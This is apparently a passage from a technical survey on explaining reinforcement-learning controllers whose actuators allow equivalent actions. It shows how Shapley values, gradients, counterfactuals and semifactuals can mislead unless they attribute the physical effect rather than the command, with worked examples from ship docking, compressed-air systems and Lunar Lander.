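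### Testing the premises

The trajectories stay the same only if the policy gets no information about which of several equivalent actions it chose. The policy trained in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) does get this information. It controls three 30-kilowatt compressors that supply a tool factory with compressed air. In the simulator, the change in tank pressure depends on the compressors' total output minus demand, so two ways of dividing the same output among the compressors give the same pressure at the next step. But the policy's inputs include each compressor's current level, so the two divisions give it different inputs at that step, and the pressures can then diverge. Only the fixed-speed compressor still has exactly equivalent commands. It switches on at a setpoint of around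 50%, and the policy receives only its on/off status, so setpoints of 60% and 90% lead to the same next state.

The premise about unlimited change has a short derivation. Let the net force be a linear function *Ba* of the action, let *d* be a null direction, and let *g* be any function of the inputs. The policy

$$\pi'(x)=\pi(x)+c\,g(x)\,d$$

then has the same effect as π for every number *c*. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values are all linear in the function they explain, so the credit of input *i* for command *k* becomes

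$$\phi_i(\pi'_k)=\phi_i(\pi_k)+c\,d_k\,\phi_i(g).$$

If input *i* has nonzero credit for *g*, this expression grows in proportion to *c*. Controller B is controller A with $g=x_2$, $d=(1,-1)$ and $c=5$.

For most machines, actuator limits keep Shapley values from growing without limit. A stern thruster on the docking ship of Gjærum and colleagues has a range of 170 kN. A Shapley value is an average of differences between expected outputs, so no input's Shapley value for that thruster's force can exceed 170 kN in magnitude. The shares can still be very uneven. If the inputs of the two-thruster vessel lie between −1 and 1 and each thruster has a limit of *U*, the factor 5 in controller B can be raised to *U* − 1. The share of $x_2$ is then 1 − 1/*U*, or 99% for *U* = 100. Output limits do not bound gradients. Adding sin(1000$x_2$) to one command and subtracting it from the other changes each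 command by at most 1 but changes its slope with respect to $x_2$ by up to 1,000.

The argument also requires a machine in which different actions can have the same physical effect. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) studies HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 inputs and six joint torques. It divides the runner's gait into ten phases and, within each phase, approximates each torque by a sum of contributions from the inputs. This explains the commands. However, each torque acts on its own joint, so different sets of torques within the torque limits accelerate the body differently. The movement therefore determines the commands, and the argument does not apply.

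Even when both premises hold, the attribution is misleading only as an explanation of the movement. It is correct about the commands, because controller B's commands do depend on $x_2$. The argument also doesn't show that training often produces controllers like B, although a reward that doesn't depend on the commands, such as the docking reward, doesn't directly discourage them.

### Adding up credit over several commands

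A controller with nine inputs and five commands has 45 credits at every time step, which is too many for someone on a ship's bridge. Gjærum and colleagues add that commands which work together, such as the force and angle of one thruster, make little sense separately. They therefore pool the credits. Their credits come from the linear formulas in their surrogate tree. If $w_{i,k}$ is the coefficient of input *i* in the formula for command *k*, they first scale the credits within each command and then add up the absolute values:

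$$I_{i,k}=\frac{w_{i,k}\,x_i}{\sum_j |w_{j,k}\,x_j|},\qquad I_i=\sum_{k=1}^{5}|I_{i,k}|.$$

The scaling is necessary because forces and angles have different units, and it makes every command contribute exactly 1 to the total unless its formula is a constant. The angle of a stern thruster that produces no force therefore contributes a fifth of the total credit, and if both stern thrusters are idle, their angles contribute two fifths. The scaling makes no difference for controller B, where $x_2$ again gets 83%. The display that Gjærum and colleagues propose for seafarers shows these pooled credits next to the total force and moment on the ship, so a viewer could easily mistake them for an explanation of that force.

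Bezold and colleagues keep the signs. They compute SHAP values for each compressor's setpoint and add them up:

$$\phi_i^{\text{total}}=\sum_k\phi_{i,k}.$$

By linearity, the signed sum is the attribution of the sum of the setpoints. It is correct for controllers A and B, because the net force is the sum of the commands. It fails when actuators differ in strength. Suppose the first thruster is twice as strong, so that $F=2u_1+u_2$. The null direction is now (1, −2). A third controller, C, commands $u_1=x_1+5x_2$ and $u_2=x_1-10x_2$, which produces a force of $3x_1$. Its signed sum for $x_2$ is −5, although $x_2$ has no effect on the force. Controller B's signed sum for $x_2$ is still zero on this vessel, but $x_2$ now affects the force, which is $3x_1+5x_2$.

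Weighting each credit by the force that one unit of the command produces corrects both errors:

$$\phi_i(F)=\sum_k B_k\,\phi_{i,k}.$$

| Net force | Controller | Commands at (1, 1) | $x_2$, absolute sum | $x_2$, signed sum | $x_2$, weighted by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1+u_2$ | A | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $u_1+u_2$ | B | (6, −4) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| $2u_1+u_2$ | C | (6, −9) | 15 | −5 | 0 |
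| $2u_1+u_2$ | B | (6, −4) | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The compressed-air system lies between these cases. All three compressors have the same rated power, so the sum of their setpoints may be a reasonable proxy for total flow as long as the fixed-speed compressor does not switch. Suppose all three have the same maximum flow, the two variable-speed compressors deliver flow in proportion to their setpoints, and the fixed-speed compressor delivers full flow above a setpoint of 0.5 and none below it. Setpoints of (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), with the fixed-speed compressor last, add up to 1.4 and deliver as much air as one compressor at full output, while setpoints of (0.3, 0.3, 0.6) add up to only 1.2 but deliver 1.6 times as much.

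The signed sum also affects how to interpret the study's main result. Bezold and colleagues found that tank pressure generally had the largest SHAP values, followed by the first value of the demand forecast, while the compressor levels had little influence. They say it is unclear whether the levels really matter little or whether the policy prioritizes pressure and demand. The levels' effects may also cancel in the sum. If a high level on one variable-speed compressor leads the policy to raise that machine's setpoint by 0.2 and lower the other's by 0.2, the level receives no credit, even though it affects which machine does the work. Separate credits for each compressor would distinguish these explanations, but the published results include only the sum.

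As a check, Bezold and colleagues compared the SHAP values with average gradients, and the two rankings mostly agreed. In one configuration, with three compressors and three forecast values, SHAP ranked a compressor level above the first forecast value and the gradients did not. Because both methods explain the policy's output, their agreement is good evidence about that output, but it cannot show whether an input affects the pressure or only how the compressors divide the work.

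### Attributing the effect

The more general approach is to explain the effect itself. Let *E* be the effect map and *s* the actual physical state. Effect attribution applies an ordinary attribution method to the composed function

$$e(x)=E\bigl(s,\pi(x)\bigr),$$

which takes the policy's inputs to an action and the action to its effect. For gradients, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial E}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x_i}.$$

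If an input changes the action only along a null direction, the product is zero. In controller B, $x_2$ changes the action in the direction (5, −5), so the changes in the two forces sum to 0.

When the effect is a linear function of the action, the linearity of Shapley values gives $\phi_i(B\pi)=B\,\phi_i(\pi)$. A user can therefore compute the credits for the commands with existing software, then multiply them by $B$. For Chin and colleagues' underwater vehicle, this would turn each input's eight thruster credits into six credits for forces and moments, and an input that raised all four horizontal thrusters equally would receive zero credit.

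This shortcut fails for nonlinear effects. Suppose a thruster that can swivel has a force of $100x_1$ kN and an angle of $60x_2$ degrees. At $x=(1,1)$ it pushes forward with 100 cos 60° = 50 kN. With unknown inputs set to zero, the Shapley calculation needs four values of the forward force: 0 with neither input known, 100 with only $x_1$, 0 with only $x_2$, and 50 with both. The credits are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,(100+50)=75,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\,\bigl(0+(50-100)\bigr)=-25,$$

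which add up to the actual 50 kN. Computing credits for the two commands first and then weighting them by the derivatives at the current action gives 50 kN to $x_1$ and −91 kN to $x_2$, a total of −41 kN for a thruster that is pushing forward. For the docking ship, the attribution method therefore has to evaluate the force equations for every combination of inputs it tries. These equations are short, so this should add little computation.

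When the effect has several components, such as the docking ship's forward force, sideways force and turning moment, effect attribution still gives each feature a separate credit for each component. Combining these credits again requires a decision about units, but the decision is now about the ship's movement rather than the command. A seafarer worried about hitting the quay could ask for the credits for the sideways force alone, or for the acceleration of the bow.

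### Holding the physical state fixed

The composed function above varies the input *x* while holding the physical state *s* fixed, which separates the policy's use of an input from the machine's own dynamics. Suppose water resistance removes 1% of a vessel's speed in each time step, so that the next speed is 0.99*v* plus a term proportional to the force, and the policy ignores speed. At 2 m/s, an attribution of the next speed that varied the physical state along with the input would credit the current speed with 1.98 m/s against a baseline of zero. That credit is due to the vessel's inertia. With the physical state fixed, the speed input correctly gets no credit. Explaining the net force avoids this particular problem in the docking simulator, where the force depends only on the commands.

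Fixing the state has a drawback when the equivalence classes depend on the state. For example, suppose an aircraft has two control surfaces, and airflow from a propeller makes the second more effective. The aircraft needs a rolling moment $x_1$, and the airflow has strength $x_2$, from 0 to 1. Each degree of deflection produces one unit of moment at the first surface and $1+x_2$ units at the second. One controller deflects only the first surface, by $x_1$ degrees, and another deflects only the second, by $x_1/(1+x_2)$ degrees. Both always produce a moment of $x_1$, so the aircraft rolls identically.

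At $x=(1,1)$, with the physical airflow fixed at full strength and unknown inputs set to zero, Shapley values give $x_1$ all the credit for the controller that uses the first surface. Without the airflow reading, the controller that uses the second surface would deflect it twice as far as necessary, so its Shapley values are 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. These values correctly reflect what would happen if the airflow sensor failed, but they differ between controllers that move the aircraft in the same way. Varying the physical airflow together with its reading would give both controllers the same values, because both then produce a moment of $x_1$, but it would again credit the policy for the machine's own dynamics.

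Effect attribution with a fixed state gives the same result for all controllers that produce the same movement only if actions that are equivalent in one state are equivalent in every state the method combines. The docking simulator meets this condition, but aircraft and state-dependent safety filters may not.

### Saturation and switches

Saturation separates the attribution methods from each other. Suppose a thruster's raw command is $90x_1+60x_2$ kN and clipping limits its thrust to 50 kN. At $x=(1,1)$ the raw command is 150 kN, and the methods give the following credits, with zero as the baseline:

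| Method | Output explained | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | raw command | 90 | 60 |
| Gradient | thrust | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | thrust | 30 | 20 |
| Shapley values | thrust | 25 | 25 |

The gradient of the thrust is zero because a small change in either input leaves it at 50 kN. Integrated gradients are nonzero because the thrust rises from zero over the first third of the path from the baseline, then stays constant. Each input therefore receives a third of the credit it has for the raw command. Shapley values divide the thrust equally because either input alone is enough to reach the limit. All three results are correct, but they measure different things, and a zero gradient in a saturated controller does not show that an input had no part in the present thrust.

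Most mean outputs of He and colleagues' 80-muscle walking policy lie beyond the limits and are clipped before they reach the muscles. The gradients of these clipped commands are exactly zero for every input, so a gradient-based explanation of the commands the muscles receive would be mostly zeros.

A fixed-speed compressor is an extreme case because the gradient of its flow is zero on either side of the switching point and undefined there. Shapley values still work. An input that moves the setpoint from 0.4 to 0.6, across the switching point, receives a credit of 0.2 for the command and credit for the compressor's full flow. An input that moves the setpoint from 0.6 to 0.9 receives a credit of 0.3 for the command and zero for the flow.

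Methods that start from a baseline also depend on what the baseline means physically. For the docking ship, setting all nine inputs to zero represents a ship lying motionless at the berth, on the correct heading, with an obstacle at a distance of zero, so it does not remove the information.

### Shapley values for actions, outcomes and predictions

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the most complete theory of Shapley values for learned controllers. It distinguishes three targets of explanation. *Behaviour* here means the choice of action, not the resulting movement. *Outcomes* are measurable consequences, such as the next state, the reward or the expected return, and *predictions* are estimates of outcomes. For each target, the paper defines a game in which the inputs are the players.

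For continuous actions, they assume a Gaussian policy with a fixed variance and explain its mean command μ(*s*). The value of a set *C* of known inputs is the average mean command over the states the policy visits in which those inputs have their present values:

$$\tilde\mu_s(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(S)\mid S_C=s_C\bigr].$$

Shapley values are provably the only way to divide μ(*s*) that satisfies four axioms. The credits must add up to the difference between knowing all inputs and knowing none, and they must be linear in the policy's mean command. Inputs that always make the same difference must get equal credit, and an input that never makes a difference must get none. These axioms apply after someone has chosen the output to explain, so the theorem is consistent with the non-uniqueness argument. Controllers A and B each have exactly one set of Shapley values for their commands, and the two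 sets differ.

Beechey and colleagues also prove that, among all functions of the known inputs, this average is closest to the original mean command in mean squared error. This error is measured on the command, so a deviation along a null direction counts as much as one that moves the machine. They give no worked example for continuous actions because this would require estimating how often the policy visits each region of a continuous state space. They note that earlier applications of SHAP to continuous policies explain the same target, with the variance set to zero. Feature attribution for the policy's output remains common. For example, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) applies it to policies for Atari and Box2D games.

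Averaging over visited states matters when inputs are correlated. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are jointly normal with mean zero, equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. If only $x_2=1$ is known, the expected value of $x_1$ is 0.8. At (1, 1), $x_2$ then gets a credit of 0.4 for each of controller A's commands, although neither formula contains it. When absolute credits are summed over the commands, the share of $x_2$ is 40% in A and 60% in B. For the net force, $x_2$ gets 0.8 out of 2 in both controllers. These effect credits stay equal because A and B visit the same states, so the averages use the same distribution. SHAP software often treats inputs as independent instead. This gives an unused input no credit, but it can evaluate the policy on input combinations that never occur. Two controllers known only to follow the same paths may have different effects for those combinations, and therefore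 different effect attributions. Averaging over visited states avoids this disagreement.

Beechey and colleagues' game for outcomes already holds the physical state fixed. The machine is in its true state *s*, and the policy chooses its action there from partial information but has full information in all other states. They develop the game for the expected return and mention the next state as another possible outcome, which they leave for later work. Replacing the return with the net force or the next state gives effect attribution as defined above.

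They illustrate the difference between behaviour and outcomes with a car that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, both roads lead to the destination and are equally long. The sign's direction and distance each get a credit of 0.25 for the probability of turning right, but neither gets any credit for the return, which is 8 either way. At the second junction, a wrong turn leads off the map, and each gets a credit of 2.5 for the return. Turning left and right at the first junction are not equivalent actions, because they take the car along different roads. Attributing the return hides this difference, which attributing the effect would show.

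For continuous commands, Beechey and colleagues suggest a Gaussian policy centred on the average command for the known inputs. If the effect is nonlinear in the command, using this policy in the outcome game can make the attributions depend again on which equivalent action the controller chooses. The thruster discussed earlier has two equivalent settings, 50 kN at +90 degrees and −50 kN at −90 degrees. One controller always uses the first setting. Another uses the first when $x_1$ is positive and the second when $x_1$ is negative, which happen equally often. Both controllers always produce the same push. With $x_1$ unknown, the second controller's average command is 0 kN at 0 degrees, which produces no force, so $x_1$ gets 50 kN of credit for a push that it does not influence.

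Computing the effect before averaging avoids this. Both settings give 50 kN, so their average is also 50 kN and $x_1$ gets no credit. The approximation method that Beechey and colleagues outline would do this by drawing a visited state that matches the known inputs and taking the policy's action in that state. They describe it for discrete actions and do not test it. For continuous controllers with equivalent actions, it is a better basis for attribution than the average command.

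### Attribution to the critic's value

Another option is to explain the critic's estimate of the expected return. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compute Shapley values from the critic and use them to weight the inputs while training the policy. They tested the method in three continuous control environments and report that it improved returns and modestly increased running time.

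When the reward does not depend on the commands themselves, equivalent actions have equal values, so attributions of the true value are the same for two policies that always choose equivalent actions. A trained critic only approximates the true value, so attributions may still differ between critics from separate training runs.

Attribution for the critic also differs in what it explains. Beechey and colleagues classify it as an explanation of predictions, and they illustrate the difference with noughts and crosses. When both players play perfectly, every game ends in a draw, so the expected return is zero in every position and no square gets any credit for predicting it. But in their example, the opponent has two marks in a line and the controller has to block. Those two marks get the most credit in the outcome game, because the controller might lose without knowing about them. Conversely,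 distance to the berth may predict a ship's return well even if the policy applies the same force at every distance.

Actions with the same physical effect can differ in value when the reward depends on how the commands produce that effect. The reward used by Bezold and colleagues subtracts the cost of electricity and a penalty for switching the fixed-speed compressor too often. Two controllers could keep the tank at the same pressure with different combinations of compressors and have different values. Feature attribution for the critic would then partly reflect the choice among actions that have the same effect on the pressure.

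### What attribution to the command reveals

Effect attribution gives the same answer for controllers A and B, so it doesn't help an engineer choose which to install. At (1, 1), B's thrusters push against each other with forces of 6 and −4, producing 10 units of thrust for a net force of 2. A needs only 2 units of thrust for the same net force. If the second thruster fails, the net force falls to 1 under A but rises to 6 under B. If each thruster has a limit of 5, B's first command is cut to 5 and the vessel gets half the intended force.

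In all these cases the problem comes from $x_2$, which receives no credit for the force on the intact vessel. Attribution for the commands gives $x_2$ credits of 5 and −5, so the problem is visible immediately. An engineer could also find it by computing the effect attribution for a vessel with one failed thruster, but would have to think of that fault first.

For a linear effect map, both kinds of information can come from one calculation. The split of an action into a part that produces the force and a part along the null directions also works for credits:

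$$\phi_i(\pi)=B^{+}B\,\phi_i(\pi)+(I-B^{+}B)\,\phi_i(\pi).$$

In controller B, the credit of $x_1$ for the two commands is (1, 1), all of it in the part that produces the force. The credit of $x_2$ is (5, −5), all of it along the null direction. An engineer could conclude that $x_1$ moves the vessel and $x_2$ only makes the thrusters push against each other.

When an input contributes to both parts, the split depends on the units of the commands. On the vessel with one stronger thruster, where $F=2u_1+u_2$, a credit of (1, 1) splits into (1.2, 0.6), which produces the force, and (−0.2, 0.4), which produces no force. Expressing the first command in units half as large makes the two thrusters equally strong per unit and changes the split. The credit for the force is 3 in either case.

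## Counterfactual and causal explanations

On a machine with equivalent actions, a counterfactual explanation can answer three different questions, which are easy to confuse:

- Which change to the inputs would have changed the command?
- Which change to the inputs would have changed the effect?
- Which change to the command would have changed the effect?

Controllers A and B from the previous section give different answers. Both produce a net force of $2x_1$, but A sends $x_1$ to each thruster, while B adds $5x_2$ to one command and subtracts it from the other. At $x=(1,1)$, the smallest sufficient changes are as follows, with ordinary straight-line distances:

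| Aim | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Move the commands by 1, by changing inputs | change $x_1$ by 0.71 | change $x_2$ by 0.14 |
| Raise the force by 1, by changing inputs | raise $x_1$ by 0.5 | raise $x_1$ by 0.5 |
| Raise the force by 1, by changing commands | (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5) | (6, −4) to (6.5, −3.5) |

The input that most easily changes B's commands does not affect the force. The last row depends only on the vessel, so each command has to rise by 0.5 whichever controller is running.

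### Inputs that would have changed the command

For the docking ship, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, look for a small change of input that produces a large change of command. Their surrogate tree divides the input space into 312 regions. The algorithm starts with the regions nearest to the current one in the tree and solves a small optimisation problem in each:

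$$\min_{x'}\ |x-x'|-(y-y')^2+\text{number of inputs changed}.$$

Here *x* and *y* are the actual input and command, and *x′* and *y′* are the alternatives. The printed formula subtracts the number of changed inputs, although according to the text, few inputs should change. The original network then computes the command for the input found, so the explanation is correct for the network even where the tree is inaccurate. Generating an explanation for the docking ship took 0.036 seconds on average.

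The squared term favours any large change of command, whether or not it changes how the ship moves. Suppose that only one of controller B's inputs may change, and by at most 1. Leaving out the count, which is the same for both inputs, changing $x_1$ scores 1 − 2 = −1 and changing $x_2$ scores 1 − 50 = −49. Lower scores are better, so the explanation is that the commands would have been (11, −9) if $x_2$ had been 2. This is correct, but the net force would still have been 2. On the docking ship, swinging the angle of an idle thruster from one limit to the other also counts as a large change. Replacing *y* with the net force corrects this, because changing $x_1$ then scores 1 − 4 = −3 and changing $x_2$ scores 1. No published study appears to have tried this replacement on the docking ship.

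Gjærum and colleagues address a different problem, that the altered input may be physically impossible. The tip of a pendulum moves on a circle, so changing only one of its two coordinates almost always gives a position the tip cannot reach. They suggest using the angle as the input or adding the circle as a constraint. Either remedy makes the alternative state possible, but the alternative command may still have the same physical effect as the original.

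Current software for policies with discrete actions has the same gap. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) present a library of four methods that all search for a state in which the policy would have chosen another action. They test it on a simulated bike-sharing scheme, where an action names a source station, a destination and a number of bikes, and they accept any change of action as a counterfactual. The action format allows the source and destination to be the same station. Unless the simulator excludes such moves, sending three bikes from a station to itself and sending five are different actions, although neither moves a bike.

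### Commands that would have improved the outcome

Other methods change the actions themselves. Saulières counts six works that compare a policy's actual sequence of states and actions with an alternative one, for example by letting a user propose an action and having the policy continue from there. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) defines a counterfactual explanation as the nearest action sequence that prevents the goal. Applying this definition requires choosing how to measure the distance between action sequences.

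Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the IJCAI conference, make this choice for continuous commands. Given a recorded trajectory, they look for another from the same starting state that earns a higher total reward with the smallest action distance

$$D=\sum_{i=0}^{n}\frac{|a_i-a'_i|}{|a_i|+\delta}.$$

The $a_i$ are the original actions, the $a'_i$ the alternatives, and δ is a positive number that prevents division by zero. For actions with several commands, a vector norm replaces the absolute value. In the paper's example, slightly different insulin doses over one hour raise the total reward from 12.8 to 13.7 at a distance of 1.13.

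Searching all possible trajectories is impractical without a model of the machine, so the method trains a new policy with TD3, a standard algorithm for deterministic policies. At the end of each episode, the algorithm subtracts λ*D* from the reward, where *D* is the distance and λ is its weight. This trades reward against distance instead of requiring a higher reward, so a generated trajectory may not be the nearest improvement, or an improvement at all.

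Users can also prescribe the action in certain states. For example, a doctor may want a patient to receive 0.03 units of insulin per step whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. Dong and colleagues remove these states from the learning problem, so the new policy learns only what to do in the others. The simulator applies the prescribed rule until the patient leaves the removed states.

They tested the method on 18 trajectories from simulated diabetes patients and 12 from Lunar Lander, each 20 steps long. The table shows the share of test trajectories for which at least one generated alternative earned more reward, averaged over seven trials.

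| Rule in constrained states | Diabetes, one patient | Diabetes, three patients | Lander, one gravity | Lander, three gravities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 44% | 81% | 82% |
| Original policy | 47% | 40% | 65% | 54% |
| Fixed action | 53% | 48% | 31% | 42% |
| Comparison: original policy run again | 44% | 39% | 61% | 50% |

Dong's AIhub summary, *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), gives the share as "over 50–80%", higher than several of these figures. The comparison policy received no further training, so some of the improvement may come from extra training alone. A second measure compares the gain in reward with the action distance. By this measure, the version without constraints beat the comparison policy in 67% and 86% of the eligible diabetes cases and in 38% and 94% of the lander cases.

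In the diabetes task, the action is a single insulin dose and different doses have different effects, so action distance is a reasonable measure of how much the treatment changes. It is not a reasonable measure of change on Lunar Lander, because different actions there can have the same physical effect.

### Action distance on Lunar Lander

The continuous version of Lunar Lander has two commands between −1 and 1, one for the main engine and one for the two side engines. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, *Lunar Lander*, the main engine is off when its command is below 0, and the side engines are off when theirs is between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside these dead bands, the throttle rises from 50% to 100%. According to the documentation, the main throttle is 50% when the command is exactly 0, but in the simulator's source code, *lunar_lander.py*, the engine fires only above 0.

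Both engines are therefore off in a quarter of the square of possible actions. All actions in that quarter are equivalent, and they earn the same reward because the fuel penalty depends on engine power, not on the command.

The source code also gives the values needed to compute a distance between effects. At full power, the main engine gives the lander an average impulse of 1.73 per step and a side engine 0.24, in the simulator's units. In the table below, the effect distance is the straight-line distance between the pairs of main and side impulses. It leaves out the turning effect of the side engines. δ is negligibly small.

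| Original action | Alternative | Plain distance | Dong and colleagues' distance | Effect distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.9, 0.4) | (−0.1, −0.4) | 1.13 | 1.15 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.52 |
| (−0.05, 0.45) | (0.05, 0.45) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| (−0.5, 0.45) | (−0.5, 0.55) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The change with the largest plain distance has no physical effect, while a change less than a tenth as large starts the main engine. Dividing by the size of the original action also distorts the distance. With δ = 0.01, changing (−0.01, 0) to (−0.5, 0) adds 24.5 to the total distance, although neither engine fires before or after the change. Doubling every command in a 20-step trajectory would add less than 20.

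Dong and colleagues do not mention the dead bands. They write that adjusting the throttle instantly changes the lander's velocity, which is not true of commands inside the dead bands. They fix the action at (0, 0) in constrained states, which are those with a sideways velocity between −0.18 and 0.18. This leaves both engines off, so a lander descending almost vertically cannot brake, which may explain why the variant did worse than the comparison policy. A fixed action of (−0.8, 0.3) would also leave both engines off. With the same learned policy, the lander would follow the same paths and earn the same rewards, but the action distances would differ.

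The dead bands don't affect the shares in the results table, which depend only on reward once the policies have been trained, but they can distort the second measure because it includes action distance. Dong and colleagues don't count how many of their steps fall inside the dead bands, so the size and direction of this distortion are unknown.

Their training procedure could use an effect distance instead. It needs only one number at the end of each episode, so the sudden jump when an engine starts is no obstacle in principle. The distance should compare impulses in the lander's own frame rather than next states, because once two trajectories have separated, their next states differ even if the engines do the same thing. It should also use average impulses, or the same random numbers for both trajectories, because the simulator randomly varies the main engine's impulse along the lander's axis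 by up to half.

An effect distance leaves many command sequences tied, so a further rule, such as choosing the smallest action distance, has to break the tie. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* recommends offering several different explanations. An effect distance would also help when a user wants these, because alternatives with very different commands may all describe the same movement.

### Different commands, same outcome

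A *semifactual* explanation describes a different situation with the same outcome, usually in the form "even if". *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) gives the example of a car that would have had to swerve even at half its speed.

Equivalent actions are a natural source of semifactuals. When the docking ship's opposed stern thrusters push against each other with 20 kN each, one semifactual is "Even if both had pushed with 80 kN, the ship would have moved in the same way." Every other action in the equivalence class gives such a statement. Gajcin and colleagues prefer surprising semifactuals, which here means actions far from the original, up to the thrusters' limit of 100 kN.

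Their definition allows the outcome to be any function of the state, but in their experiments the outcome is the policy's action, so a semifactual is valid only if the policy would choose exactly the same action in the altered state. This is too strict for controller B. If $x_2$ rises from 1 to 10, its commands change from (6, −4) to (51, −49), and the case fails the test. With the net force as the outcome, which the definition already allows, the case is valid, because the force would have been the same even if the second reading had been ten times as high.

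Such statements can mislead if they leave out some of the changed commands. A statement beginning "Even if the port thruster had pushed with 80 kN" is true only if the starboard thruster changes as well. Gajcin and colleagues cite psychological research in which semifactuals made outcomes seem more inevitable, so an incomplete statement could suggest that the port thruster doesn't matter.

The evidence that semifactuals help users is weak. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) reports that its counterfactuals improved users' understanding of a policy compared with a baseline method. Users rated its semifactuals highly, but these had no significant effect on understanding. Neither study tested statements about equivalent commands.

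### Did the left thruster turn the vessel?

Suppose someone explains a turn to starboard by saying, "The vessel turned because the left thruster was at 40 kN." Under the *but-for* test, familiar from law, this claim holds if the vessel would not have turned had the left thruster not been at 40 kN. The test is difficult to apply because one must decide what the thruster would have been doing instead.

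The ship assumed earlier has two stern thrusters 35 metres behind its centre and 3 metres to either side, and a bow thruster 25 metres ahead of the centre. In this example, the left stern thruster pushes forward with 40 kN, the right one pushes forward with 10 kN, and the bow thruster is off. Together they produce 50 kN of forward force and a moment of 90 kilonewton-metres (kNm) to starboard.

| Replacement | Forward force | Turning moment |
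|---|---|---|
| Left thruster at 0, others unchanged | 10 kN | 30 kNm to port |
| Left thruster at 20 kN, others unchanged | 30 kN | 30 kNm to starboard |
| Left thruster 20 kN ahead and 2 kN to port, right thruster 30 kN ahead, bow thruster 2 kN to starboard | 50 kN | 90 kNm to starboard |

With the left thruster at zero, the ship turns the other way, so the claim passes. At 20 kN the ship still turns to starboard, but with a third of the moment, so the claim passes only if it is about how strongly the ship turned. The last replacement is an equivalent action, so the ship moves exactly as before even though the left thruster is no longer at 40 kN, and the claim fails.

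One network produces all the commands together, and it may never output zero for the left thruster while leaving the others unchanged. This supports using the equivalent action as the replacement, despite the objection that it also changes the other thrusters and so introduces a new cause of the turn. The objection doesn't apply in some cases of saturation, because a command beyond its limit can change without any effect while all the others stay constant.

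Both verdicts are correct, each for its own contrast. Switching the left thruster off would have made a difference, but the turn did not require that thruster's particular setting. The statement "the vessel turned because its thrusters produced 90 kNm to starboard" holds under either contrast, since every equivalent action produces the same moment. A claim about a single thruster should therefore name its contrast, for example "at 40 kN rather than off, with the others unchanged".

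Zero is not always a neutral contrast. If wind turns the bow to port with 90 kNm, the same thruster settings hold the ship on its heading, and switching everything off makes it turn. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I Do That?*, illustrate this with a game character next to a bomb who loses health by doing nothing. They also reject the definition that an action controls a change whenever some other action would have led to a different one, because a character would then control a box merely by standing beside it. They compare the effect of an action with the average effect of the alternatives:

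$$e_{\text{controlled}}(a)=e(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a}\bigl[e(\tilde a)\bigr].$$

Earlier methods found the controlled parts of a scene by training a model to predict the action from two successive images. In Corcoll and colleagues' test, such a model predicted the action with 88% accuracy but failed to mark the pixels that the action controlled. Their own network separately estimates the average effect and the difference from it. In games with discrete actions, it identified the character, the boxes it pushed and lights it switched on from a distance.

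This formula always gives equivalent actions the same result, because it uses only the action's effect. But the average depends on how the alternatives are weighted. If the main command on Lunar Lander is drawn uniformly from its range, the average main engine power is 37.5%, so firing at 60% is 22.5 percentage points above average. If designers widened the dead band to three quarters of the range, the average would fall to about 19%, and firing at 60% would be 41 points above it, although the engine had not changed. Averaging over engine powers instead of commands would avoid this.

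### Perturbing the actions of a trained policy

An experimenter can disturb the actions in many ways and measure the results, instead of choosing one replacement. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) adds a small random shift to each action before the machine executes it. The method learns two functions from many disturbed episodes. One condenses the states and actions of an episode into a single number, the high-level cause, which predicts the total reward. The other condenses the shifts into a change in that cause. Training makes the simplified model respond to shifts almost as the full simulation does.

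They applied this to two policies that swing a pendulum upright. They shifted the torque during the first 75 of 200 steps and measured the reward over the rest. The first policy received more reward when swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. For the second, the method indicated that more negative torque late in the disturbed period would help. The recorded episodes confirmed this, as the policy often let the pendulum tip over at the top and then swung it through a full turn.

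In a third experiment, a simulated robot arm returned table tennis balls. The analysis linked high rewards to swinging the arm back before the ball arrived and then forward, and low rewards to swinging forward too early. It also indicated that balls towards the outer edge of the table or bouncing close to the net were harder to return, and the positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this.

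The arm has four joints and eight artificial muscles, so it is over-actuated. A shift along a null direction changes neither the path nor a reward that depends on the path, so an accurate reduction should give it no weight. This holds only approximately on this arm, because raising the pressure in two opposing muscles may leave the torque on a joint unchanged but can stiffen the joint, and the policy receives the pressures as inputs. Kekić and colleagues report findings about the movements of the arm and ball, but do not report testing whether the method ignores such shifts.

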